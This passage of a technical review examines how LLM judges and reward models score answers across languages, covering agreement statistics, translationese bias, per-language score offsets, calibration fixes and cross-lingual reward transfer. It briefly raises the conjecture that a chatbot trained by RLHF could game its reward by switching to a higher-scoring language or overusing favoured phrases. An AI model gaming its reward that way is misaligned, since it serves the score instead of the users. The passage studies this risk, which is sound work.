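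These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. Parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain, so Fu and Liu had the judges assess only correct reference answers. A good judge then says "correct" almost every time, so the agreement expected by chance, which kappa discounts, is very high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates the effect with two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the shared ratings were "yes" and one was "no", but 0.77 when they were split 27 to 26. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that all kappa-like measures have this weakness, including Fleiss' kappa.

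In Fu and Liu's study, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67 percent of the answers to reading questions, yet its kappa across languages was 0.14. The kappa formula gives an agreement of 95.4 percent expected by chance and 96.1 percent observed, so any two languages nearly always led to the same verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, but much lower raw agreement, 79 percent by the same calculation.

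In a follow-up, *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) paired each question with either its correct answer or an incorrect one, with equal probability. On two datasets that test understanding of causes and of short stories, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were right in 83 to 95 percent of cases, but kappa was only 0.18 to 0.44.

The kappa here also depends on how the verdicts were coded. GPT-4.1 was right on 94.6 percent of the story items. At that accuracy, with half the answers wrong, coding whether the judge called each answer "correct" or "incorrect" would give a kappa of at least about 0.78. The reported value is 0.29, so Fu and Lu probably coded whether each verdict was right. In that case, the two judges gave matching verdicts in about 77 to 93 percent of comparisons between languages.

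On this reading, the low kappas still show that many of a judge's errors fell on different items in different languages. A judge that failed only because some questions were too hard would tend to get the same questions wrong in every language. Random variation could also cause the disagreement, so Fu and Lu used a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, to compare repeated judgements in one language with one judgement in each of several languages. Adding languages produced at least one right verdict more often than adding attempts did, so random variation does not explain all of the disagreement. Fu and Lu then use such disagreements to make the judge reconsider.

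The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its grades. Fu and Liu, like Gureja and colleagues, wrote theirs in English. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) compared nine ways of instructing four openly available judges in 27 languages. When they translated the instructions into the language of the answer, Gemma 3's average grade rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32 on the same answers. Part of Gemma's rise reflects its unusually low grades under the plain English instructions. In machine translation, the ranking of instructions by the grades they produced was moderately similar across judges for high-resource languages, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The correlation was only 0.04 for low-resource languages, so instructions that raise one judge's grades in Yoruba may not raise another's.

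### A preference for translated-sounding text

Translated text often keeps traces of the original language, such as unusual word order or overly literal phrases. Linguists call such text translationese. If a judge scores translationese higher, a translated benchmark may misrepresent how the judge scores answers that people or chatbots write directly in Hindi.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge is biased towards machine-translated text, using reading questions in 30 languages (ten each high-, medium- and low-resource), with 200 items per language. Each item paired a human-written text with a version made by machine back-translation, so that the second text would have the typical traces of machine translation. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted only the cases in which it chose the same text both times. They measured bias as the share of these cases in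 which the judge chose the machine version.

GPT-4o showed the bias across the whole range of languages, but it was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. Only a score above 0.5 would indicate a general preference for translationese. A score of 0.25, for instance, means that the judge chose the human text three times out of four. The measure also counts the human text as the better one in every pair. That is reasonable on average, but back-translation may leave some short answers almost unchanged.

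Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to choose the machine version when a language model's internal representation of it was closer to English, and when its words were easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, but they suggest how a judge trained mainly on English could come to reward Hindi that resembles English.

In M-RewardBench both answers are machine translations, so a general preference for translationese would largely cancel out within each pair, unless one answer showed more signs of translation than the other. The judge might also find translated Hindi easier to assess than ordinary Hindi, in which case its benchmark score would be too high. Some of the same models score lower on MM-Eval, a multilingual benchmark that is not a parallel translation of one set of items. GPT-4o scored 85.8 percent on M-RewardBench and 71.9 percent on MM-Eval.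 But the questions differ as well as the language, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of translation.

### Where researchers check their judges

Researchers can test whether an LLM judge works in a language by comparing its verdicts with those of speakers of that language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined how often they do so. Of 650 papers in an archive of language research that mentioned LLM judges, 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of these, the researchers compared the judge with people or with reference labels in at least one language. In two others they checked only the judge's consistency, and in the remaining eight they did not check the judge directly.

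Checks are therefore common, but they often leave out languages that need them. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers without a check, three used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba, where a check would be most useful because the judges are likely to be weakest. The review covers one archive up to November 2025, and its search terms would have missed papers that mention only the name of a particular language.

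A check in the target language is also more informative than high agreement between languages. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would probably make nearly the same choices in Hindi and English, but Hindi speakers might still disagree with it much of the time.

### What a changed choice can mean

If a reward model prefers one answer in English and the other in Hindi, the translation may have introduced errors, the model may process Hindi poorly, or it may have learned a real difference in what speakers of the two languages prefer. Translated benchmarks provide some evidence about the first two possibilities but very little about the third.

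Gureja and colleagues measured the effect of translation quality by translating the benchmark with both Google Translate and a weaker system, NLLB 3.3B. The models scored 1 to 3 percent higher on the Google Translate version. This difference is large compared with the 3 percent that generative judges lost on average between English and the other languages. Some of that loss may come from errors that remain in the Google translation. Gureja and colleagues did not test a professional translation, which would help to show how much.

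Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers in a sample of items. Before the team filtered and refined the data, the speakers' choices matched the English labels in 84.1 percent of cases in Hindi, 86.7 percent in Indonesian and 80.0 percent in Spanish. Afterwards the figures were 94.2, 95.3 and 98.0 percent. These later figures are weaker evidence that the labels still held after translation than they appear, because they are not independent of the earlier ones. Most disagreements concerned safety items in which the speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the safety items were meant to test.

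That is a sensible way to build a test that rewards refusals of harmful requests, but a poor way to find out whether speakers of different languages want the same thing, because it removes some of the disagreements that might reflect a difference. One Indonesian item is about using valerian root and kava to treat anxiety. One answer gives general guidance on preparing them, and the other declines to help. People could reasonably disagree about which answer is better, and their judgments may depend on how familiar herbal remedies are to them.

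The newer scores make it plausible that much of the gap in 2024 came from models reading these languages poorly. The translations haven't changed, so the higher scores of Skywork and Qwen3.6 cannot come from better items. Either the models have become better at reading and comparing answers in these languages, or they have seen some of the items before, which is hard to rule out from scores alone because the benchmark has been public since 2024. Still, translation errors would be present for every model, and scores around 90 percent suggest that few items have errors that reverse the right choice.

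The design largely cannot detect the third possibility. In the example of the grieving user, suppose the English label favours the advice about rest and friends. A model that prefers the religious answer in Hindi is marked wrong whether it misunderstood the Hindi or correctly predicted what most Hindi speakers would choose, while a model that applies English preferences everywhere gets full marks. For advice on grief, this scoring assumes that the same answer should be preferred in both languages, which is the question under study.

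Reward models may change their choice when someone rewords an English answer, so some of the disagreement between English and Hindi could come from rewording. To account for this, researchers could also paraphrase the English pairs, then subtract the rate at which paraphrasing changes the choice from the rate at which translation does. Fu and Lu's repeated judgements control for random variation, but not for rewording.

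Translated pairs also cannot reveal whether a model scores all answers in one language higher than those in another, because each comparison is between two answers in the same language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues report in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that the scores of judges and reward models differ greatly between languages. High pairwise accuracy does not rule out such differences.

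## Whether a score means the same in every language

A reward model can rank answers equally well in Hindi and English and still score every Hindi answer higher. The usual training method doesn't prevent this, because it uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### Why comparisons leave the offset open

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and add to it a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then:

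sigmoid([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The added quantity cancels, whatever its size. The training penalty depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't change either. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in this way, and call the ambiguity a well-known issue with this family of models.

A Hindi translation of an English prompt counts as a separate prompt, so c(x) can be 0 for all English prompts and 1.5 for all Hindi ones, a language offset of 1.5. If annotators compare answers only with others in the same language, even a million comparisons contain no information about the offset. More Hindi preference data of this usual kind would help a model rank Hindi answers, but would not determine how high their scores should be.

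A finished model still has some offset between languages, as a by-product of how it computes scores. A classifier reward model applies the same final weights to its internal representation of a text in every language. If Hindi text produces slightly different representations from English text with the same meaning, all the Hindi scores may shift, and training on comparisons does not correct this. Developers sometimes subtract a constant from every score afterwards so that the average is zero, but this leaves the difference between languages unchanged.

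The algebra shows that an offset is possible, but not how large it will be or which language it will favour. It does not apply to generative judges, most of which learned to grade without Bradley–Terry training. Their grades may also differ between languages, but for other reasons.

### Where an offset cancels and where it doesn't

Suppose answers A and B score 2.0 and 1.0 in English, and their Hindi translations score 3.5 and 2.5. A ranks above B in both languages, but under a fixed cut-off of 2.2 both Hindi answers pass and neither English answer does.

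The offset doesn't affect best-of-n selection if all n answers are in one language, because it raises all their scores equally. It also cancels in DPO, which compares two answers to the same prompt.

The case of RLHF is more complicated. In theory, the best possible chatbot gives each answer this probability:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies each numerator, and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x) / β). The probabilities stay the same, so a pure offset does not change which chatbot is best.

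Real training gets there by trial and error, and the offset can make this harder. Many algorithms compare each reward with a baseline, then make an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The baseline can be the average for one prompt or the average over a mixed batch of prompts:

| Answer | Score | Score minus the prompt's own average | Score minus the average of all four |
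|---|---|---|---|
| English A | 2.0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| English B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Hindi A | 3.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| Hindi B | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

With the pooled baseline, the algorithm discourages the better English answer and encourages the worse Hindi one. This evens out over many samples, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add to 1, so they cannot all rise. But each training step uses only a few samples, so the offset makes the steps noisier. Rafailov and colleagues warn that training can become unstable without a term that adjusts for the prompt.

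Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has such an adjustment built in. It samples several answers to one prompt and normalises their rewards within the group, usually by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes any constant offset or difference in scale, provided all the answers are in one language.

If a chatbot answers one prompt in several languages, the offset differs between answers and no longer cancels. In the example, the worse Hindi answer (2.5) would outscore the better English one (2.0).

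In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) train a chatbot by having it answer each question in several languages, because the right answer sometimes appears in only one. For example, when the chatbot was asked in Japanese which city has Ferragamo's flagship store, its sampled answers in Japanese and English were Rome, while its French answer was Florence, which is correct. Each answer's reward was its similarity to a reference answer, as measured by a language model. The researchers had to deal with systematic differences in these similarity scores between language pairs, which appeared even when the two texts were exact translations.

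Guo and colleagues therefore measured the average score for each pair of languages on 30 translated answers. They then subtracted the amount by which that pair's average exceeded the overall average from each of its scores. An alternative version replaced each score with its position in the distribution for that pair. Without a correction, the differences in average scores would also have affected which languages the chatbot practised in, because the method learns to favour languages with higher average rewards.

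With the full method, a small Qwen model's average over five benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 32.2, compared with 30.4 under ordinary GRPO. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, and the reward was a similarity score rather than a model learned from preferences. Still, the case shows that an offset can become a practical problem when answers in different languages are compared with each other.

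### Smaller gaps and ways to anchor the scale

Languages can also differ in how far apart the scores of good and bad answers are. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a version of the formula with an explicit noise term:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((quality of A − quality of B) / b)

The larger b is, the more the judgements vary at random. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1.5. If b is 1 in English and 2 in Hindi, annotators choose A 82 percent of the time in English and 68 percent of the time in Hindi. A standard reward model has no separate term for noise, so it learns a gap of 1.5 in English and 0.75 in Hindi. Hindi labels might be noisier because the annotators had worse instructions, or because Hindi speakers disagree more about these answers.

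The smaller gap leaves the ranking intact but weakens training. In RLHF with β at 0.5, a gap of 1.5 multiplies the optimal chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(3), or about 20, while a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by only about 4.5. The gap could also shrink without any Hindi labels, if a model trained on English reads Hindi less well and so separates good answers from bad ones less sharply.

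Comparisons across languages could fix the offset. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and argue that comparisons across prompts can produce better reward models. Their argument is about prompts in general, but it extends naturally to languages. A bilingual annotator could read an English question with its answer and a Hindi question with its answer, then say which question got the better answer. The two offsets are now on opposite sides of the comparison:

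sigmoid([r(English) + c(English)] − [r(Hindi) + c(Hindi)])

If annotators split evenly between an English answer and its faithful Hindi translation, the model can fit their choices only by giving both the same score. The method depends on the annotators being impartial, since someone who finds English more authoritative would bias the scores towards English.

Another way to fix the level is to train on labels for single answers. *WildReward* describes a reward model trained on 186,000 answers from real conversations. A language model rated the reaction in the user's next message on a scale from rejection to explicit satisfaction. Each label applies to one answer, so adding a constant to all the scores would worsen the fit. On 948 other answers, this model was better than reward models trained on comparisons at separating the answers users liked from those they disliked.

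The data cover only English and Chinese, however, and nobody has shown that scores are comparable between the two. Labels for single answers also reflect users' rating habits, which comparisons remove. If Chinese users complained less about equally bad answers, the model would learn to score Chinese answers higher.

### An audit in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the differences by having eight evaluators score the same content in English and 22 other languages, using RewardBench and its multilingual version. Four were generative judges that graded answers from 1 to 5: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, the only one trained specifically for multilingual evaluation. The other four were classifier reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each evaluator scored about 400 answers per language, 100 from each of the benchmark's four categories.

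On average, the judges graded Hindi highest, at 3.71, and Italian lowest, at 3.20, with English at 3.25. A developer who used these grades to compare a chatbot's quality across languages might conclude that it answers better in Hindi, although the answers are the same.

The reward models use different scales, so Zhou and colleagues normalised their scores before averaging them. Greek had the highest average, at 0.54, followed by Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, while English had the lowest, at −0.54. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators.

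Languages with less text tended to receive higher scores. Zhou and colleagues estimated the amount of text from each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between this share and the average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that, of any two languages, the one with less text always scored higher. The association was weaker for the judges.

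"Lower-resource" is relative here. None of the 23 languages has very little text, and the classification that Zhou and colleagues reproduce from the benchmark puts Hindi, Arabic and Persian in the high-resource group. One exception to the trend is Indonesian, which is in the middle group but had one of the lowest averages among the reward models.

Individual evaluators differed a good deal. The language averages of two reward models built on Llama had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation was close to zero for some other pairs of evaluators. Both M-Prometheus and the reward model Skywork-Gemma gave English their highest average on reasoning. A developer would therefore have to measure whether a particular model favours Hindi over English rather than assume that it does.

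The offset also depended on the kind of request. On the normalised scale, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 1.62 on harder chats, 1.46 on safety, 0.97 on ordinary chats and 0.46 on reasoning. If each language's offset were constant, the gap would have been the same in every category.

### What happens under one cut-off

To test how such differences would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues set one cut-off for each evaluator and category, at the median score across all languages, and compared the share of answers above it in each language. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43.0 percentage points on harder chats, 36.9 on safety, 33.8 on ordinary chats and 20.1 on reasoning.

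On safety, the Skywork-Llama reward model accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy differed less, at 93 percent in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model correctly preferred the answer that challenges the premise to the one that agrees with it in both languages. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it was rejected in English and accepted in Ukrainian.

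Pairwise accuracy sometimes reveals the problem, although Zhou and colleagues stress that it does not and describe it as above 90 percent throughout. The four reward models averaged between 83 and 91 percent on ordinary chats and safety, and one scored only 56 percent on Hebrew chats. The better evidence for their claim comes from the cases with accuracy above 95 percent, where acceptance rates still differed by as much as 34 points.

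Chance may also account for part of the gaps between languages. With 100 answers per language, an acceptance rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about five points, so the highest and lowest of 23 such rates would differ noticeably by chance alone. Chance matters less here than it would with separate samples, because every language has the same answers. It could hardly explain a gap of 40 points.

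Deployed filters can have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite research finding that Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is, would moderate about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Perspective API is not a reward model, and the harm in this case was removing too much in one language rather than too little.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two judges that they call "frontier" models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Both graded Hindi and Hebrew generously, and English was among the three lowest languages in every test:

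| Judge and category | Highest minus lowest average grade | Correlation with amount of text | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, harder chats | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, harder chats | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

Qwen3 reasoned before it graded, so reasoning first does not remove the differences. But neither judge is still a frontier model, and GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, so the strongest current models may grade more evenly.

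### Does uncertainty raise scores?

The Bradley–Terry formula allows an offset between languages in either direction, so it cannot explain why several evaluators, including judges, favoured similar languages. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model scores Hindi more leniently when its estimates of Hindi quality are uncertain.

The researchers measured uncertainty by how improbable each answer was under the language model from which the reward model was developed. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability. An answer's surprisal is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Across the 23 languages, the correlation between average surprisal and average score was 0.81 with all four reward models combined.

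The correlation was weaker overall when Zhou and colleagues calculated it separately for each of the four models in each of the four categories. It was significantly positive in nine of the 16 cases and averaged 0.38. The values ranged from 0.86 for BTRM-Qwen2 on harder chats to −0.66 for Skywork-Gemma on reasoning, where surprising languages received clearly lower scores.

The measure is also a sum over tokens, so it depends on how many tokens a text splits into. Under one of the Llama models, the average surprise was 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the per-token figures were almost equal, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all the difference therefore comes from Hebrew text splitting into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that the sum is the right measure because surprise and the number of tokens rise together in less familiar languages, so dividing one by the other hides the model's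 uncertainty. But the sum can hardly distinguish uncertainty from length. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of judges in English. If evaluators respond to the number of tokens, a Hebrew answer could score higher just because it has more of them.

The values per token are also implausibly high. A model that guessed evenly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average only about 12, so the calculation may contain an error.

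Zhou and colleagues also used three measures of uncertainty that don't rely on token probabilities. The reward model URM scores five attributes of an answer, and they used the disagreement among those scores and URM's own estimate of its variance. For the third measure, they sampled five judgements of each answer from each of two judges and measured how much these differed in meaning. On all three measures, languages with more uncertainty had higher average scores, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.73. This supports their explanation, although the disagreement among URM's attribute scores is hard to interpret. Its correlation with the score was 0.92 for single answers, so the spread between the attributes may simply grow as the score rises.

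Next they tested whether uncertainty accounts for the whole effect of language. They fitted three regressions that predicted the score from surprise, from language, and from both. Adding language to the surprise-only regression significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. The share of variance explained rose by 1 to 19 percentage points, with the largest rise for Skywork-Llama on harder chats.

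If uncertainty alone raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. On harder chats, they scored significantly higher in all 23 languages under BTRM-Qwen2 and significantly lower in all 23 under URM. On safety and reasoning, the relationship between surprise and score was positive on average for every model. Total surprise increases with the number of tokens, so these results may partly reflect how highly each model scores long answers to each kind of request. Uncertainty probably contributes to the differences between languages, but the cause is unclear.

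### What subtracting the offset repairs

The simplest correction is to add or subtract a fixed amount from all of a language's scores so that their average equals the overall average. In the earlier example, the averages are 1.5 for English and 3.0 for Hindi, and the overall average is 2.25. The correction adds 0.75 to the English scores and subtracts 0.75 from the Hindi ones, so A scores 2.75 and B scores 1.75 in both languages. With the cut-off at 2.2, A now passes and B fails in both. Keeping the raw scores and using cut-offs of 1.45 for English and 2.95 for Hindi would have the same effect.

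Zhou and colleagues applied this correction to the four reward models:

| Category | Acceptance gap before (points) | Acceptance gap after (points) | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 33.8 | 13.5 | 55.2% |
| Harder chats | 43.0 | 13.0 | 66.9% |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 | 56.9% |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 | 64.8% |
| All categories | 33.4 | 11.6 | 60.9% |

Subtracting each language's deviation makes the languages' averages equal by definition, so the correction had to remove 100 percent of the variation between them. Zhou and colleagues treat this figure as confirmation that one number per language captures those differences. The reduction of 60.9 percent is a real result, but it may be optimistic, because they estimated the offsets from the same answers on which they measured the improvement, and did so separately for each category. A filter in use would have to score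 new answers, sometimes without information on whether a request belonged under chat or safety.

The correction also requires averages calculated from the same content in every language. If a developer calculated them from a chatbot's ordinary traffic, and its Hindi answers really were worse, subtracting the difference would hide the lower quality. Survey researchers face the same risk when they correct for answering habits. Language-specific cut-offs are also unreliable for text that mixes languages.

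The gap that remains has more than one source. For an answer i in language ℓ, the factor equation from survey research, with a term added for differences between items, becomes:

score(i, ℓ) = intercept(ℓ) + loading(ℓ) × quality(i) + item difference(i, ℓ)

The language offset is a difference in intercepts, and subtracting averages deals only with that.

Differences in loading would make scores more spread out in some languages than in others. After the correction, the standard deviation of the reward models' scores was 5.92 in English and 4.70 in Hindi, with Persian and Turkish similar to Hindi. This fits the idea that reward models separate good answers from bad ones less sharply in some languages. The evidence is indirect, however, because these figures describe the spread over many different prompts, while ranking and RLHF depend on the gap between two answers to the same prompt.

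Item differences arise when a particular answer scores unusually high or low in a particular language. Zhou and colleagues found that each answer's average over all languages accounted for 81.2 percent of the variance in the corrected scores. The other 18.8 percent was tied to particular items in particular languages, and this share ranged from 10.8 percent for BTRM-Qwen2 to 25.3 percent for Skywork-Gemma. Differences in loading probably explain little of it, since 17 of the 23 languages had standard deviations within about 10 percent of one another.

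Of the three kinds of difference, only item differences can reverse the order of two answers, if the loadings are positive. Suppose A is better than B by 1.0, but the Hindi translation of A reads badly and loses 1.2 points. The model then scores B higher. Not all of the 18.8 percent can reverse the order. If an unusual Hindi prompt raises the scores of both its answers, the increase cancels in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues scored only one answer per prompt in this analysis, so their figures cannot show how much of the variance would cancel.

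### Other explanations

Zhou and colleagues audited only answers that the benchmark marks as the worse of a pair, because their scores vary more than those of better answers, which often score near the top of the scale. This choice makes it hard to tell an offset from a difference in loading. Suppose a good answer has a quality of 2 and a bad one a quality of −2, and both languages have an intercept of 0. If the loading is 1 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, the answers score 2 and −2 in English but 1 and −1 in Hindi. Someone who looked only at the bad answer would see a Hindi score one point higher and might mistake the difference for an offset, although the good answer scores one point lower in Hindi.

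An evaluator that misses faults in languages it handles less well would produce this pattern. The narrower spread of Hindi scores fits this explanation, as do the large gaps on safety and harder chats, where faults may be harder to detect. Bad answers would pass a filter under either explanation, but subtracting an offset calculated from bad answers would push the scores of good Hindi answers down even further. Scoring the better answers as well would show which explanation is right.

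Translation could also raise the scores. Gureja and colleagues built the benchmark by translating English texts with Google Translate and having people review the results, although Zhou and colleagues describe the multilingual texts as the work of professional human translators. Every comparison with English therefore also compares original text with mostly machine-translated text.

Machine translation may make a bad answer look better by smoothing out clumsy or hostile wording. Evaluators may also favour the style of machine translation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found this bias in GPT-4o, and it was strongest in low-resource languages, which resembles the pattern in the audit. Translation could explain that pattern only if it affected some languages more than others, because the French and Spanish texts were also translated and scored almost as low as English. However, the bias appeared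 when GPT-4o chose between two texts in the same language, and nobody has shown that it raises the scores of classifier reward models.

Researchers could translate answers that people wrote in Hindi into English. If the Hindi originals still scored higher than the translations, a preference for translated text could not explain the difference. Professional translations of the existing items would also show how much of the 18.8 percent comes from poorly translated items.

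Differences in the wording of the translated grading instructions could also raise the judges' grades in some languages. They cannot explain the overall pattern, though, because the reward models received no instructions and their scores followed the amount of text more closely than the judges' grades did.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a chatbot in RLHF might learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages. This is a conjecture, because they did not train a chatbot, but in theory the incentive could be strong. Suppose an answer gains 1.5 points by being in Hindi, β is 0.1, and the chatbot initially answers in Hindi one time in 10,000. The formula for the best chatbot multiplies the odds of a Hindi answer by exp(15), or about 3.3 million, so the chatbot would almost always answer in Hindi.

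That calculation assumes that the offset applies when the question is in English and the answer is in Hindi, but in the audit the question and answer were always in the same language. A reward model may well give a low score to an answer in the wrong language, which would remove the incentive to switch languages. Developers can also block the switch directly, as Guo and colleagues did by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer was not in the requested language.

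## Experiments that train a reward model in one language and use it in another

Benchmarks and score audits test a reward model on its own. Developers use reward models to improve chatbots, so a more practical test is whether a reward model trained on English judgements leads to better answers in other languages. Researchers have tested this by using a reward model trained in one language to select a chatbot's answers, or to train the chatbot, in another.

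### Summaries in six languages, dialogue in three

Wu and colleagues ran the first systematic test. For summarisation, they used data in which people had marked single summaries as good or bad in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese. For dialogue, people had compared chatbot answers in English, Spanish or Russian. They trained a separate reward model for each language and task, then tested each one on every language.

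The chatbots had learned each task from examples in the target language, but not yet from preferences. For best-of-n selection, the chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt. Wu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which worked for summaries but not for dialogue. Judges compared the resulting answers with the original chatbot's, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement. The language models PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 judged answers in every language, and people judged answers in English and Spanish.

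People preferred the new answers in every combination they judged, with win rates from 51.9 to 71.4 percent. The highest was for a Spanish reward model that selected English dialogue. Most developers need the opposite direction, but when the English reward model selected Spanish dialogue, people preferred the result only 52.0 percent of the time. The win rate was 65.0 percent with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 58.0 percent with GPT-4. The human figure comes from about 100 comparisons, so its standard error is around five points and it is no evidence of an improvement. The English reward model clearly helped with Spanish summaries, where people preferred the new version in 67.4 percent of cases after best-of-n selection and 65.9 percent after reinforcement learning.

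A reward model trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the target language. The table gives win rates, as judged by PaLM-2-L, for summaries chosen by best-of-n selection. For the last column, Wu and colleagues machine-translated the English training data into the target language before training the reward model.

| Target language | Reward model trained in the target language (%) | English reward model (%) | Reward model trained on translated English data (%) |
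|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 47.9 |
| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 64.9 |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 53.1 |

The English reward model came first in all five languages. Of these, human judges assessed only the Spanish summaries. They rated the Spanish reward model slightly higher, at 69.0 percent against 67.4, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

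A good reward model could not make up for a chatbot that wrote poorly in the target language. When Wu and colleagues used machine-translated English examples to teach the chatbot to summarise, the summaries that the English reward model selected lost to the original chatbot's in all five languages, winning only 14.4 percent of comparisons in German. Some of this loss came from a mismatch in style, because the English examples summarised different kinds of text.

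### Why a reward model from another language might do better

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of particular words. For example, if raters happened to like several Spanish summaries that began with "en resumen" ("in short"), the Spanish reward model may give extra points for the phrase, and training will then push a Spanish chatbot to overuse it. An English reward model might also favour "in short", but a Spanish chatbot hardly ever writes those English words, so it would rarely get the undeserved points.

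If this is right, an English reward model should work better than one trained on the same judgements after translation, since only the second has learned to react to particular Spanish words. Across all 30 pairs of different languages, the average win rate was 58.8 percent for direct transfer and 57.5 percent for translated training data. When the source was English, as in the table, direct transfer averaged 64.7 percent and translated data 58.7. But when the target was English, translated data did slightly better, at 51.5 percent against 49.9, which the explanation does not predict. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may also have contributed to the difference.

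They also tested how well a simple formula based only on the words in a summary could reproduce each reward model's scores. The formula explained 65 percent of the variance when a reward model scored its own language and 63 percent when it scored another. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is tiny.

The quality or amount of English data could explain the table just as well. The English reward model for summaries learned from 14,031 ratings, and the others from 7,679 to 8,741. With best-of-n selection, PaLM-2-L also preferred the English reward model for English summaries, where its quirks should have done the most harm. Reinforcement learning gives a chatbot more opportunity to exploit quirks, and there the results fit the explanation based on quirks better. On English summaries, a Vietnamese reward model trained on 7,844 ratings had a human win rate of 66.2 percent, compared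 with 61.4 percent for the English one. But each figure is based on about 250 comparisons, too few to establish a difference of this size.

Some of the transfer may have come from a preference for long answers, which requires no knowledge of Spanish and so would carry over easily. On Spanish dialogue, the English reward model agreed with the human choice in 68.4 percent of pairs, and a rule based only on length agreed in 68.1 percent. The reward models measured more than length, but they agreed with the length rule on 72.6 percent of dialogue pairs, compared with the 56.6 percent expected from their accuracy alone.

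### English data against translated data

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used newer models and kept the amount of training data constant. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs about safety, helpfulness and other qualities, and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a classifier reward model on each version, starting from two multilingual 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. To test the reward models, they translated RewardBench into the same four languages.

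The table shows the English-trained model's pairwise accuracy minus that of the model trained in the test language, in percentage points. Each cell lists Llama first, then Qwen.

| Test language | Ordinary chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 | +4.3 / +2.6 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 | +6.0 / +3.2 |
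| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 | +4.3 / +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 | +4.6 / +2.8 |

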